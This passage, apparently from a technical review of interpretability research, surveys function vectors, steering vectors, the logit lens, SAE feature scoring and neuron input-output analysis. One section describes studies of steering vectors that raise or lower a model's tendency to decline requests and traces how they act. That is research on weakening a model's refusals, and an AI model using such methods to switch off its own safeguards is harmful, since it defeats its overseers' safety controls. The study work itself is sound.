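| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

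Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains information beyond its top tokens. The clearest example is the English-to-French vector, which works even though its top tokens are nonsense.

The test is better at ruling out that a vector works by favouring a short list of words than a long one. A vector that slightly favoured every capitalised word in the vocabulary would also lose most of its effect if it were rebuilt from only 100 of those words. There are far fewer capital cities, and the country-to-capital vector keeps more of its effect than the others when rebuilt. It may well work partly by favouring capital cities in general, while the model's own knowledge determines which one it outputs.

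The last column provides little evidence about tokens. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so a vector that matched the original perfectly on every token would point in the same direction. Any shortfall in accuracy must come from an imperfect match or from the vector's length, which the lens mostly ignores.

Results on list tasks are harder to explain by a fixed set of favoured tokens. A vector for "capitalise the last item in this list" reached 64 per cent accuracy, although a boost to capitalised words would favour the first item as much as the last. Todd and colleagues also built vectors for list tasks by arithmetic. To the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, they added the one for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first. With the resulting vector, the model named the capital of the last country in 60 per cent of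 cases, compared with 15 per cent with a vector extracted directly and 32 per cent when it was given ten examples instead. Not all tasks combine this way, and the same arithmetic reached only 6 per cent for translating the last item into French.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with the logit lens on a larger scale. The study covers 12 tasks, from forming plurals to spelling a word backwards, and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf's vectors are differences in means between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones. They include differences from the whole residual stream, whereas those of Todd and colleagues include only the output of selected heads.

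Nadaf counted steering as successful if its accuracy was above 10 per cent at the best layer and strength, and decoding as successful if, at some layer, the lens ranked the right answer's first token among its top ten in more than 10 per cent of cases. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests, 10 passed only the steering test, 3 passed only the decoding test and 1 failed both. In the base version of Llama, steering with the vector for capital cities reached an accuracy of 88 per cent with the best templates (66.5 per cent on average over all eight), but the lens found the answer in at most 5.6 per cent of cases.

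Nadaf concludes that function vectors can steer a model through directions that the unembedding can't decode. The main comparison is weak evidence for this, because the lens was applied to runs without the vector. Llama's accuracy on capitals in those runs was only 8 per cent, so the residual stream may not have contained the answer. The comparison shows only that the vector changed what the model did.

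Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. In Llama, it still found the right capital in at most 7.8 per cent of cases. This is surprising because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so it should have found the right capital whenever the steered model was about to name it. The discrepancy probably comes from a difference in scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, usually five, but the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. For example, a steered model that writes "the city of Paris" would pass the first test but might fail the second.

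In the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, the vector for object colours raised the lens's success rate from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent on one template. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write readable answers into the stream, while those in Llama and Gemma change attention or the MLPs without leaving readable traces. But the models may also differ in how soon they give the answer, which would produce the same difference in results.

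### What an unreadable vector shows

Nadaf also applied the lens to the vectors themselves. Vectors for past tense, plurals and Spanish translation steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet their top 50 tokens contained fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman" and almost no correct answers. In Llama, the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the lens showed answers in the stream only at layers 28 to 32. Nadaf infers that the vectors encode instructions, such as "form the plural", which the layers in between carry out.

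Part of this inference is sound, because the logit lens measures a vector's direct effect, apart from normalisation. If that effect mainly favours gibberish, the vector probably doesn't work by directly raising the answers. This isn't certain, since a vector can raise a fragment's logit by 2 and the right answer's by 1, and the answer's logit will still be higher if the fragment's started far below it.

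It is less certain that a vector with an indirect effect acts as an instruction. Later layers might turn the vector into the same boost for past-tense verbs in every context. The vector would then act on tokens, even though decoding it directly gives gibberish. Such a boost could explain much of the vector's success, because the base version of Llama already gave the right past tense in half of all cases without a vector. Across the six models, steering worked best on the tasks that the model already did better without it.

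One of Nadaf's examples shows how easily we can confuse whether the lens can read the answer in the stream with whether the vector favours readable tokens. The vector for giving a word's first letter is among the "steerable but not decodable" cases in three models, because the lens couldn't find the right letter in the stream. But about 82 per cent of that vector's top tokens were relevant to the task, mostly single characters. A vector that makes all letters more likely, while the model's own computation picks the right one, would fit both results.

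Readability also depends on which vector is used, not just on the task. Todd and colleagues found plural nouns and past-tense verbs at the top of their readings for the same two tasks that gave gibberish in Nadaf's study. They used different models from Nadaf's and took only the outputs of certain attention heads.

A reading through the averaged Jacobian, as in the J-lens, would help here because it includes the average response of later layers. There are two main possibilities:

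- If the past-tense vector then yielded past-tense verbs, it would have a consistent effect on tokens that the logit lens had missed.
- If it still yielded gibberish, any small push along it would have no consistent effect on recognisable tokens, which would support Nadaf's view.

Neither result would be conclusive, because a function vector may act only in prompts unlike the ordinary text over which the Jacobian was averaged. A better test would compute the Jacobian separately for many task prompts, check whether the vector favours the same tokens each time, and then repeat the comparison at full steering strength. Neither Todd and colleagues nor Nadaf read function vectors this way, and Nadaf leaves the tuned lens for future work.

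### Vectors that carry the format of their examples

Nadaf's vectors worked about as well across template styles as within one, which suggests that they contain little information about a prompt's wording. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested larger changes of format. They extracted function vectors for seven concepts in two Llama and two Qwen models, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles.

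They tested the vectors on prompts that mixed two tasks. One prompt to Llama 3.1 70B gave examples of antonyms and of translation into French, then the word "salty". Without steering, the model's top choice was the start of "salé", at 49 per cent, and "sweet" had only 2 per cent. Antonym vectors from the three formats had very different effects:

| Format of the examples | Largest rise with the function vector | Largest rise with the concept vector |
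|---|---|---|
| open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| open-ended, French | "su", 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| multiple choice | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The *concept vectors* in the last column come from different attention heads than the function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues picked heads whose outputs were similar for prompts about the same concept, whatever the format. In all four models, none of the top five concept-vector heads were among the top five function-vector heads. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. They also did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a task already present rather than start one.

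The opening bracket looks like a token-level effect, since it has nothing to do with antonyms. The foreign-language part of the vectors looks more abstract. Vectors extracted from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French translations almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did. A general signal to answer in a foreign language would have this effect, because French was the only foreign language in the test prompts, whereas a fixed boost to Spanish words would not. One function vector may therefore combine an abstract instruction with a tendency to start answers with particular tokens.

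Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that function vectors and task vectors work unevenly across models. In Nadaf's results, the vector for naming a word's category had an accuracy of 90 per cent in the base version of Gemma but only 8.5 per cent in the base version of Llama. Llama could barely do the task even with five examples in the prompt, when its accuracy was 9 per cent. The failure of a function vector is therefore poor evidence about how output directions work unless the model can do the task without it.

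### Following a vector through attention

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports a case where later layers do make an unreadable vector readable. It studies vectors that make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B more or less likely to decline a request.

A steering vector can affect an attention head through its queries and keys or through its values. To separate these two effects, Cheng and colleagues ran each model with and without the vector at every step of the answer. They then repeated the steered run with one of the two parts fixed at its unsteered value.

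| Change to the steered run | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Attention weights fixed at unsteered values | 8.8% |
| Values fixed at unsteered values | 64.0% |
| Vector removed from the input to the values | 47.0% |
| Vector removed from the input to the MLPs | 45.2% |

The steering vector hardly needs to change where the heads look. Its effect through the values has a simple form. If $s$ is the steering vector, $\gamma$ holds the learned scales of the normalisation and $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to what it copies, the head adds a multiple of

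$$\text{svv}^h(s) = (s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV}^h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Cheng and colleagues call this the *steering value vector*. Its direction doesn't depend on the prompt, and only its size varies with the context. Sinii and colleagues found the same kind of constant contribution from one head in their mathematics model.

In Gemma, the logit lens gave top tokens such as "httphttps" and the Italian word "disambiguazione" for one steering vector. After the same vector passed through a head in layer 16, the top tokens were "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". A head in layer 23 gave "wouldn", "don" and "isn", the beginnings of negative contractions. The vector's effect was therefore consistent and readable one step later. This is direct evidence that a vector can favour particular tokens even when the logit lens gives gibberish.

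The readings need some caution because Cheng and colleagues displayed a selection from the top 20 tokens of the most important heads, and one head's vector made sense only after they reversed its sign. A model also wouldn't normally use the word "prohibition" to decline a request. The layer-16 vector may represent an idea that later layers use, whereas the contractions in layer 23 are closer to words the model might write. The MLPs also matter a great deal, but Cheng and colleagues didn't examine what the MLPs do with the vector.

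Cheng and colleagues also found that about 10 per cent of the connections between components after the source layer were enough to reproduce 85 per cent of the effect. In Gemma and Llama, they compared vectors from three training methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and each vector still worked when confined to another's circuit. Dissimilar input directions can therefore affect the output through mostly the same circuit, at least for this one behaviour and at one source layer per model.

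### Measuring a whole response

Most of the evidence on direct and indirect effects comes from the logits of a single next token. Measuring only those logits can miss a vector's effect if the model begins its answer the same way with and without it. The opposite error is to attribute a whole answer to the vector when it changed only the opening word, as with "To" in the mathematics experiments.

Cheng and colleagues deal with both problems by measuring every position in the answer. They first let the steered model write a complete response $y_1, \dots, y_r$. At each position $i$ they give the steered and unsteered models the same text up to that point and compare their next tokens. If $y_i^*$ is the unsteered model's choice, the measure is

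$$m_i = z(y_i) - z(y_i^*)$$

where $z$ is the logit in whichever run they are testing. They skip positions where both models choose the same token and average over the rest. Because the earlier text is the same in both runs, a change at the first word doesn't automatically count as a change at the fiftieth. They repeat the procedure with the unsteered model's response as the shared text.

To estimate how much each connection contributes, Cheng and colleagues add the vector at ten increasing strengths and average the gradients. Because this average covers the range from no steering to full steering, it can capture some effects that a single Jacobian would miss.

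*Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which compares contrasting prompts in an unsteered model to find the attention heads where steering should work best. Cheng and colleagues point out that this method finds where to steer, while theirs traces how the effect of steering spreads.

Measuring the whole response would be especially useful for function vectors. Todd and colleagues noticed that their English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the rest of the sentence after translating the requested word. A test of the first token would have detected only the one-word translation.

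### From an injected concept to a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Naming the concept might need little more than a boost to the word "bread", much as in Anthropic's "lightning" experiment. But it isn't obvious why a vector for bread would favour "Yes", the correct answer to the first question.

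Some concept vectors might still happen to point towards "Yes". To check this, the researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. A direct effect on the logits changes sign when the vector does, so it should make "Yes" more likely in at most one direction. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model reported an injected thought both times, which direct promotion of "Yes" can't explain.

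The researchers traced the route with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They identified two groups of features:

- *Evidence carriers* are most common just after the injection and become more active as the vector gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms for "granite", and others to many concepts.
- *Gates* are in layers 45 to 61 and favour the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

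When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their level without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They had to reset about 441,000 evidence carriers to get a similar effect. The gates favour "No" directly, so the final step is close to acting on tokens, but a large and varied set of features determines whether the gates are on.

Direct logit attribution was misleading for "Yes". Resetting the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection. The model outputs "Yes" mainly because something has suppressed "No".

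The researchers also trained a single vector to improve these reports. Adding it at layer 29 raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts, with no false alarms. The SAE features that best matched the layer-29 vector were for function words and punctuation-like delimiters, while the logit lens on such vectors showed "YES", most clearly for layers 33 to 36.

The two readings measure different things. The feature reading shows which features the vector changes most, and the lens shows which output tokens it favours. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* combines the two kinds of information in a method called *steering attribution*. Let $s$ be the strength of the vector, $A_f$ the activation of feature $f$ at one layer, and $L$ the output of interest, such as the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No". Then

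$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_f \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s} + \text{a term for what the SAE fails to capture}$$

Suppose the vector raises one feature by 10 units, where each unit adds 0.01 to $L$, and another by 1 unit, where each unit adds 2. The first feature ranks highest in the feature reading but contributes only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to $L$, compared with 1 × 2 = 2 for the second. For larger pushes, the researchers add up these products over the range from zero to full strength.

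The "YES" reading could explain much of the better detection. If "Yes" is 10 logits behind "No" without an injection and 2 behind with one, adding 5 to "Yes" in both cases changes only the second answer, so it creates no false alarms. But a boost to "Yes" can't explain why the trained vector also made the model name the right concept about 22 percentage points more often in a test where the researchers had already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it.

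The trained vector had side effects in longer answers too. In one test, the researchers planted hints in exam questions and checked whether the model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. On one set of questions, the vector reduced the rate of such mentions from 37.5 to 21.5 per cent and made the answers about half as long. Neither change would have been visible in the logits of "Yes" and "No".

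## Do the directions that detect a feature also produce it?

The SAE features that best matched the trained introspection vector were for function words and delimiters, but the vector made the model more likely to say "Yes". Labels such as "function words" usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they describe what the feature detects, which may differ from what the model produces when the feature is turned up.

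An SAE detects a feature with its encoder vector, but steering with the feature adds its decoder vector. In an SAE for the residual stream, the two vectors are usually related because the decoder rebuilds the activation that the encoder reads. But even if they were identical, the feature might not produce what it detects, because the SAE is trained to rebuild the activation at one layer, regardless of how later layers use it. For example, if a direction represents that the last word was "primary", later layers may use it to predict "school".

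Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model write about war, which someone who had read only the activating texts would not have guessed. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain the connection.

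### Scoring the two sides

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score a feature's input and output sides separately. Both scores start from the list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder vector.

For the *input score*, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where the activation peaks. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction of them that are also on the list:

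$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score*, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature. They then find the listed token that the steered model ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is the change that steering causes in

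$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

The rank has little effect on the output score in practice. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can have at most 99 tokens ranked above it, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000, so the first factor is over 0.999. The score is therefore very close to the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show how different the sides can be:

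| | Layer 8 feature | Layer 22 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top lens tokens | variants of "primary" | variants of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Text under strong steering | "school school school" | "hair hair hair" |

At moderate strength, the layer-22 feature produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The layer-8 feature had no useful effect at low or medium strength. At high strength, it made the model write as if the previous word had been "primary". So the layer-8 feature affects the output through later layers that turn "primary" into "school".

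A high output score means that the tokens the decoder vector directly favours still rank highest after the later layers respond. The score therefore tests for token-level action, although Arad and colleagues measure it in only one context. A feature that made the model treat France as the subject would probably score low, because the prompt "In my experience," gives the model no reason to name France, Paris or the euro.

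### Where each score is high

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Arad and colleagues found features with high input scores as early as layers 0 and 1. The input score depends on the logit lens, which often gives gibberish in early layers, but the lens works for at least those features. An early direction may resemble a token's unembedding vector because it encodes the current input token.

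High input and output scores rarely occur in the same feature. Arad and colleagues don't give a percentage, but in their plots most features lie close to one of the axes, with a few exceptions. One exception, a layer-18 feature, has "contact" as its top lens token, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", which is further down the list. Another has "Long" near the top and produced "term". In both cases the model seems to continue from the detected word instead of repeating it.

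To check this, they measured how often the generated token and the top lens token occur next to each other in ordinary text, compared with chance. The two tokens occurred together more often for features with an input score of at least 0.1 than for other features, regardless of output score. Features with a high output score and a low input score usually produced the top lens token itself. The few features that score high on both are therefore poor evidence that features produce what they detect, because what they detect and what they produce are often neighbouring words.

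### Does choosing by output score rescue SAEs?

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs were poor at steering. For each layer tested, the benchmark takes 500 concepts from SAE feature labels, which describe what the features detect. The researchers steer a model towards each concept while it answers ordinary instructions. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

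AxBench also tests how well each method detects concepts. Difference-in-means was among the best methods at detection, but it steered much less well than prompting. It uses the same vector for detection and steering, so a direction can detect a concept very well but produce it poorly. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. Steering scores barely changed, going from 0.191 to 0.186 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.140 to 0.143 at layer 31.

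Arad and colleagues suspected that many of the chosen features were simply the wrong kind. They reran the SAE part of the benchmark, first with all the features and then with only those whose output score was at least 0.1. The last three rows are Wu and colleagues' own results for other methods:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
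| SAE, rerun with high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered features with AxBench's published scores. Their own rerun already scored much higher than AxBench's before any filtering, possibly because it used a different sample of instructions or because the language model's ratings were unstable. Compared with that rerun, filtering improved the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by 21 per cent at layer 31, so most of the apparent gain at layer 31 did not come from the choice of features.

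The scores at layer 20 also rise unevenly as the filter gets stricter, from 0.293 without a filter to 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and finally 0.546, which suggests a good deal of noise.

The comparison between methods is also uneven. The filter drops concepts whose features score badly rather than finding better features for them, while the other methods are scored on the full set. Some concepts may be easier to steer towards by any method, and the filter may favour those. Rescoring the other methods on the concepts that remain would settle this.

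The selection result is a partial answer to AxBench. Some features steer well even though an average over all features doesn't show it, and they can be picked out without labelled data. At layer 31, these features did better than ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. But they did worse at layer 20, and prompting was about twice as good at both layers.

In a separate test on the two Gemma models, Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 lens tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Features from late layers averaged about 0.8, so depth explains only part of the gain. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count both depend on the same 20 tokens. The AxBench result is better evidence because its judge rates the concept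 rather than a list of tokens.

Features chosen by what they detect can still improve steering when they are used to clean up another vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, kept the 1,000 to 10,000 features whose activations differed most between examples with and without a concept, and used them to clean up difference-in-means vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering improved by 4 to 10 percentage points on five of six behaviours and got slightly worse on the sixth. These results are the best of four settings on only 50 prompts each, so the real gains may be smaller.

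*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) steered with increasing numbers of top-ranked features on three tasks. Steering did not keep improving under any ranking method as features were added, and beyond a certain point, features with little or negative effect began to outweigh the useful ones.

### Describing a feature by its effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for descriptions that would predict what steering does. They compared three ways of collecting material about a feature, which a language model then summarised in words:

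- *MaxAct* uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- *VocabProj* applies the logit lens to the feature's vector and takes the top and bottom 50 tokens.
- *TokenChange* turns the feature up in 32 random prompts and takes the 20 tokens whose logits change most on average.

VocabProj measures only the direct effect. TokenChange also includes the response of later layers, but like the J-lens it averages over contexts, so it can miss effects that depend on the context.

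To test a description, researchers steered the model with the feature and with two other random features, and collected 12 short texts for each. A second language model read the description and had to pick the matching set of texts, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, it picked correctly 49.2 per cent of the time with MaxAct descriptions, 56.5 per cent with VocabProj and 54.9 per cent with TokenChange. Combining all three kinds of description raised its success rate to about 66 per cent.

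MaxAct did better in the opposite test, in which a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature. Each kind of description therefore best predicts the side it describes, input or output, as one would expect if what a feature detects differs from what it produces. But the difference isn't large, and descriptions of what a feature detects still predict its effect far better than chance.

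The difference between VocabProj and TokenChange on steering was within the margin of error. This suggests that, averaged over contexts and layers, the response of later layers adds little that a short description can capture. VocabProj was worse in early layers and gradually improved with depth, which fits the direct effect's share growing with depth.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features side by side:

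| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| similar | 41% |
| different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| the effect is a broader version of what the feature detects | 23% |
| no clear relation | 13% |

In one case of the second kind, a layer-19 feature activates on political events and milestones but promotes words for days, weeks and months. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so the sample excludes features that are hard to describe on one side. The share with no clear relation may be higher among features in general.

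Knowing which tokens a feature promotes or suppresses can sometimes help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never activated on a large dataset and wrote prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features but only 9 per cent of the MLP features. For many of the features that activated, one such token after the start-of-text marker was enough. The gap between the two types fits the difference in training, because a residual-stream SAE reconstructs the same vector that later layers receive, whereas an MLP's output need not resemble anything in its input. But the team tried about 1,600 prompts on each feature, so some may have activated by chance.

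### What neurons read and write

Single neurons allow a more direct comparison, because both sets of weights belong to the model itself. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared them in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Neurons in these models have two input vectors. If $x$ is the normalised residual stream, a neuron adds

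$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, or a close variant of this. Swish is near zero for strongly negative numbers and close to $x$ for large positive ones, so $w_{\text{gate}}$ mostly decides whether the neuron is on. The other factor can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add $w_{\text{out}}$ in one context and subtract it in another.

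Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{out}}$ and each input vector, and count a similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a match:

| Type | What the neuron does |
|---|---|
| Enrichment | adds more of the direction it detects |
| Depletion | removes the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | adds more of a direction if the gate detects another |
| Conditional depletion | removes a direction if the gate detects another |
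| Proportional change | adds or removes the gate's direction, depending on the other input |
| Orthogonal output | writes a direction that matches neither input |

Suppose $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both point along the direction for "review", and $w_{\text{gate}}$ detects that a verb should come next. If the stream has 3 units along the gate direction and 2 along "review", the neuron adds $2.86 \times 2 \approx 5.7$ units of "review". If the stream has −2 units of "review" instead, the neuron subtracts 5.7. The neuron therefore amplifies the existing "review" component, whether positive or negative, but only when $w_{\text{gate}}$ detects that a verb should come next.

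In Llama 3.2 3B, which Gerstner and Schütze treat as typical, about a quarter of neurons write to a direction they detect. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11 of 28, where most of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. A cosine of 0.5 is a loose match, since only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector. But two random directions in that model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap cannot be chance.

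In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end, where depletion neurons become more common. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B activates where "again" is one of several possible next words, and makes "again" less likely. Amplifying this neuron to get more of the word it detects would therefore have the opposite effect. The text that follows often continues with "meanwhile" or "instead".

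Even enrichment neurons rarely write exactly what they read. Their cosines stay clearly below 1, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that such a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write the related idea "Dublin". This remains a hypothesis, because they mainly analyzed weights and haven't yet run ablations. The individual neurons they describe are all from late layers, and they chose them because they were easy to interpret. The trend with depth doesn't hold for every architecture. In GPT-2, whose neurons have no separate gate, depletion neurons appear mostly in earlier layers.

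Arad and colleagues found that early features do not produce what they detect. Their finding need not conflict with the results above, because the two studies measure production at different points. An enrichment neuron adds its direction to the stream right after detecting it, whereas Arad and colleagues' output score measures what the model finally predicts. An early neuron could strengthen the direction for "primary" and so lead the model to predict "school".

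### Texas and "say Austin"

Anthropic's work on tracing a model's steps distinguishes features that represent a concept from features that make the model say a word. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a trained substitute built from features that are easier to interpret. The researchers then draw an *attribution graph* for one prompt, which shows how features contribute to one another and to the answer.

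In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic applied this method to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model outputs "Austin", it activates features for Texas, which is not named in the prompt, and features that promote naming a capital. Together these activate features that Anthropic labels "say Austin", which raise the logit of "Austin".

The Texas features and the "say Austin" features both make "Austin" more likely here, so we can't distinguish them by the answer alone. Their effects differ in other prompts. A question about the largest city in the state should still activate the Texas features, but they should now make "Houston" more likely, while a "say Austin" feature would still make "Austin" more likely.

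The attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the features in the original model. When they swapped the Texas features for those of California, the answer became "Sacramento". A feature that only promoted the word "California" would not have done this, but a vector that favoured every word linked to California might have, as with the France swap.

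The "say Austin" features also show why the texts that activate a feature can be a poor guide to its effects. Such a feature is active just before the model writes "Austin", so its activation may peak on a word like "is". A label based on that word would leave out the feature's effect, which is to make the model more likely to write "Austin".

### Close to the input is not the same as abstract

The description of late features as being about tokens holds up fairly well, but early features are not generally abstract, and many respond to a single input token. *Tokenized SAEs*, an earlier study of a widely used set of SAEs, found that many of their features mainly reflect simple statistics of the input. It suggests that SAEs learn these features partly because some tokens are far more common than others in the training data. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the SAEs and not from the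 model.

Features are better described in three stages. Early features tend to be about the token the model has just read, middle ones about concepts, and late ones about the token it is about to write. The J-lens bands in Claude follow much the same pattern, except that the lens's output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Input and output scores cannot test this description on their own, because neither measures abstractness. Here is how three kinds of feature would probably score:

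| Feature | What activates it | What it makes more likely | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | the word "primary" | "school" | high | low |
| Texas | Dallas, Houston, Texas | depends on the question | fairly low | low |
| "say Austin" | text that leads up to "Austin" | "Austin" | low | high |

Only the first row is a measured case. If the guess about Texas is right, concept features would explain why both scores are low in the middle layers. But meaningless features would also score low on both, as would features for which the logit lens is inaccurate.

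A feature can also be abstract in what it detects but not in what it does, or the reverse. Suppose an early feature activates only on the token "France", so that what it detects is not at all abstract. Adding it where the prompt names another country could work much like replacing that country's name with "France". Its effect would then be abstract, because the resulting change in the answer would depend on the question. A "say Austin" feature is the opposite case, since many different questions can activate it but it always affects the same word.

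The number of layers before the output therefore seems to limit how abstractly a direction can act without determining how abstract its meaning is. To separate the two, researchers could take a set of features from every layer and test each feature twice. In the input test, they would swap the activating words for synonyms or translations and check whether the feature stays active. In the output test, they would turn the feature up in many unrelated contexts and compare the changes in the logits, with and without later layers frozen. As of 2026, no study seems to have run both tests on the same features. If the three stages are right, early features should fail the input test but have effects that vary with the context, middle features should pass it and also have varying effects, and late features should favour the same few tokens in every context.
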